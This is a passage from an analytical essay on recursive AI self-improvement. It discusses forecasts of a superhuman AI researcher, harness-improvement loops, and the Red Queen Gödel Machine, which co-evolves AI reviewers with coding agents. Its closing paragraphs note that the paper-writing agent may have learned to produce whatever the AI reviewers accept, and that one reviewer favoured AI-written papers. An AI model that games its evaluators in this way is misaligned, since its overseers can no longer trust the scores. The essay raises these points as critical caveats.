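Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also changed their forecasts after METR's report. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the report, the most bullish of them had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

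METR's estimate is good reason to expect faster progress than before, but weaker evidence that the pace will keep rising. Even Cotra's tenfold speedup does not clearly meet the economists' condition. If labour counts for half of research, the speedup multiplies research effort by √10, or about 3.2. That averages 7% for each of the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and less if Anthropic's best internal model scores higher than Opus 4.8. The latest points may have added more than the average, and they are the ones that matter for what happens next.

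Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early slowdown, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### Small loops that learn from earlier rounds

Small loops are easier to study because researchers can hold the staff, model and budget constant, but the evidence from them is mixed. For example, AIDE²'s improved agent was not measurably better than the experts' agent at making further improvements.

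*HARNESS²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop that keeps lessons about how to improve a harness. For each new task, an editing model proposes two changes to a standard harness, one for general weaknesses and one for the subject of the task. The model runs both versions, compares what they did with the original run, and combines the changes that seem to have helped. It then stores the resulting harness in a library, with notes on what worked and when. The next task starts from the standard harness again, but the model has a larger library to draw on.

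Libraries that Xu and colleagues built with more exploration led to stronger edits on later tasks, even when the loop ran no extra trials on those tasks. A library from one benchmark of professional work also raised scores on another. This is direct evidence that earlier improvements can help with later ones, but it does not show that the benefit keeps growing. The model's weights, the instructions for each stage and the rule for choosing changes all stay fixed, so the loop can improve only through what it stores. Stored experience does not always help. The web essay reports that turning memory on made no difference in many scenarios in PAST-Bench, a test of whether memory helps agents in later episodes.

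### Changing the test as the agent improves

A loop may also stall because its evaluator no longer separates good changes from bad ones. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student, argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that the test used to score a self-improving agent also limits how good the agent can become. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluator improve along with the agent.

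For a coding agent, the evaluator is an AI reviewer that judges proposed changes to software. The search works in phases:

1. One reviewer stays frozen for the whole phase and grades the work of every coding agent.
2. Meanwhile, the loop develops rival reviewers and tests them on a fixed set of software changes that are already known to be acceptable or not.
3. At the end of the phase, the best rival takes over if it did better on that set than the current reviewer.
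4. The loop deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because grades from two different reviewers are not comparable.

Iacob and colleagues compared this method with a similar search whose evaluator never changed. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra and scored coding agents with the tests from DeepSWE, a software benchmark. Partway through, after spending the same amount, they had found about equally good agents. The fixed-evaluator search then found nothing better, while the other kept improving. On held-out tasks, the final agent from the fixed-evaluator search solved 75.0% and the other search's agent solved 82.1%, compared with 68.8% for the unmodified model at the same reasoning setting.

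This result does not show that a fixed test sets an absolute limit on improvement. Both searches used the same benchmark tests, and the first stalled with a quarter of the held-out tasks unsolved, so the tests could still have detected a better agent. The reviewer apparently helped by giving the search more information. Most of the accepted edits were also to code that the coder and reviewer share, so work on one could benefit the other.

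The size of the advantage is uncertain because each method had only one main run on this benchmark. The reported percentages are consistent with 112 graded attempts. If that count is right, the gap is eight attempts and could easily be due to chance.

A smaller experiment with repeated runs supports the same conclusion. Agents wrote reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. One version of the loop placed a growing obstacle in the robot's path as the search went on, while the other kept the walking task unchanged. The researchers then tested whether the reward functions could also train the robot to jump. All five searches with the changing task produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five with the fixed task. The average score was also 19% higher with the changing task.

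A changing evaluator matters most where no automatic test exists, as in writing scientific papers. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the new method's writer and 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator search. No human expert judged the papers, so the writer may partly have learned to produce what AI reviewers accept. The new method's lead over a human-engineered program in mathematical proofs is open to the same doubt, because it depended on the system's own grader.

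The examples used to test the reviewers still limit the method. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the loop checks each candidate on all N examples, it can replace a reviewer at most N times, because each replacement must get at least one more example right than the last. A reviewer that learns to match the examples perfectly also learns any errors in them.

To go beyond the examples, the loop also rewards new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer accepted. This corrected a bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones, while the new reviewer accepted both at similar rates. But the rule treats every AI-written paper that the previous reviewer accepted as a mistake, including any good ones, and the new reviewer matched the human decisions less often.
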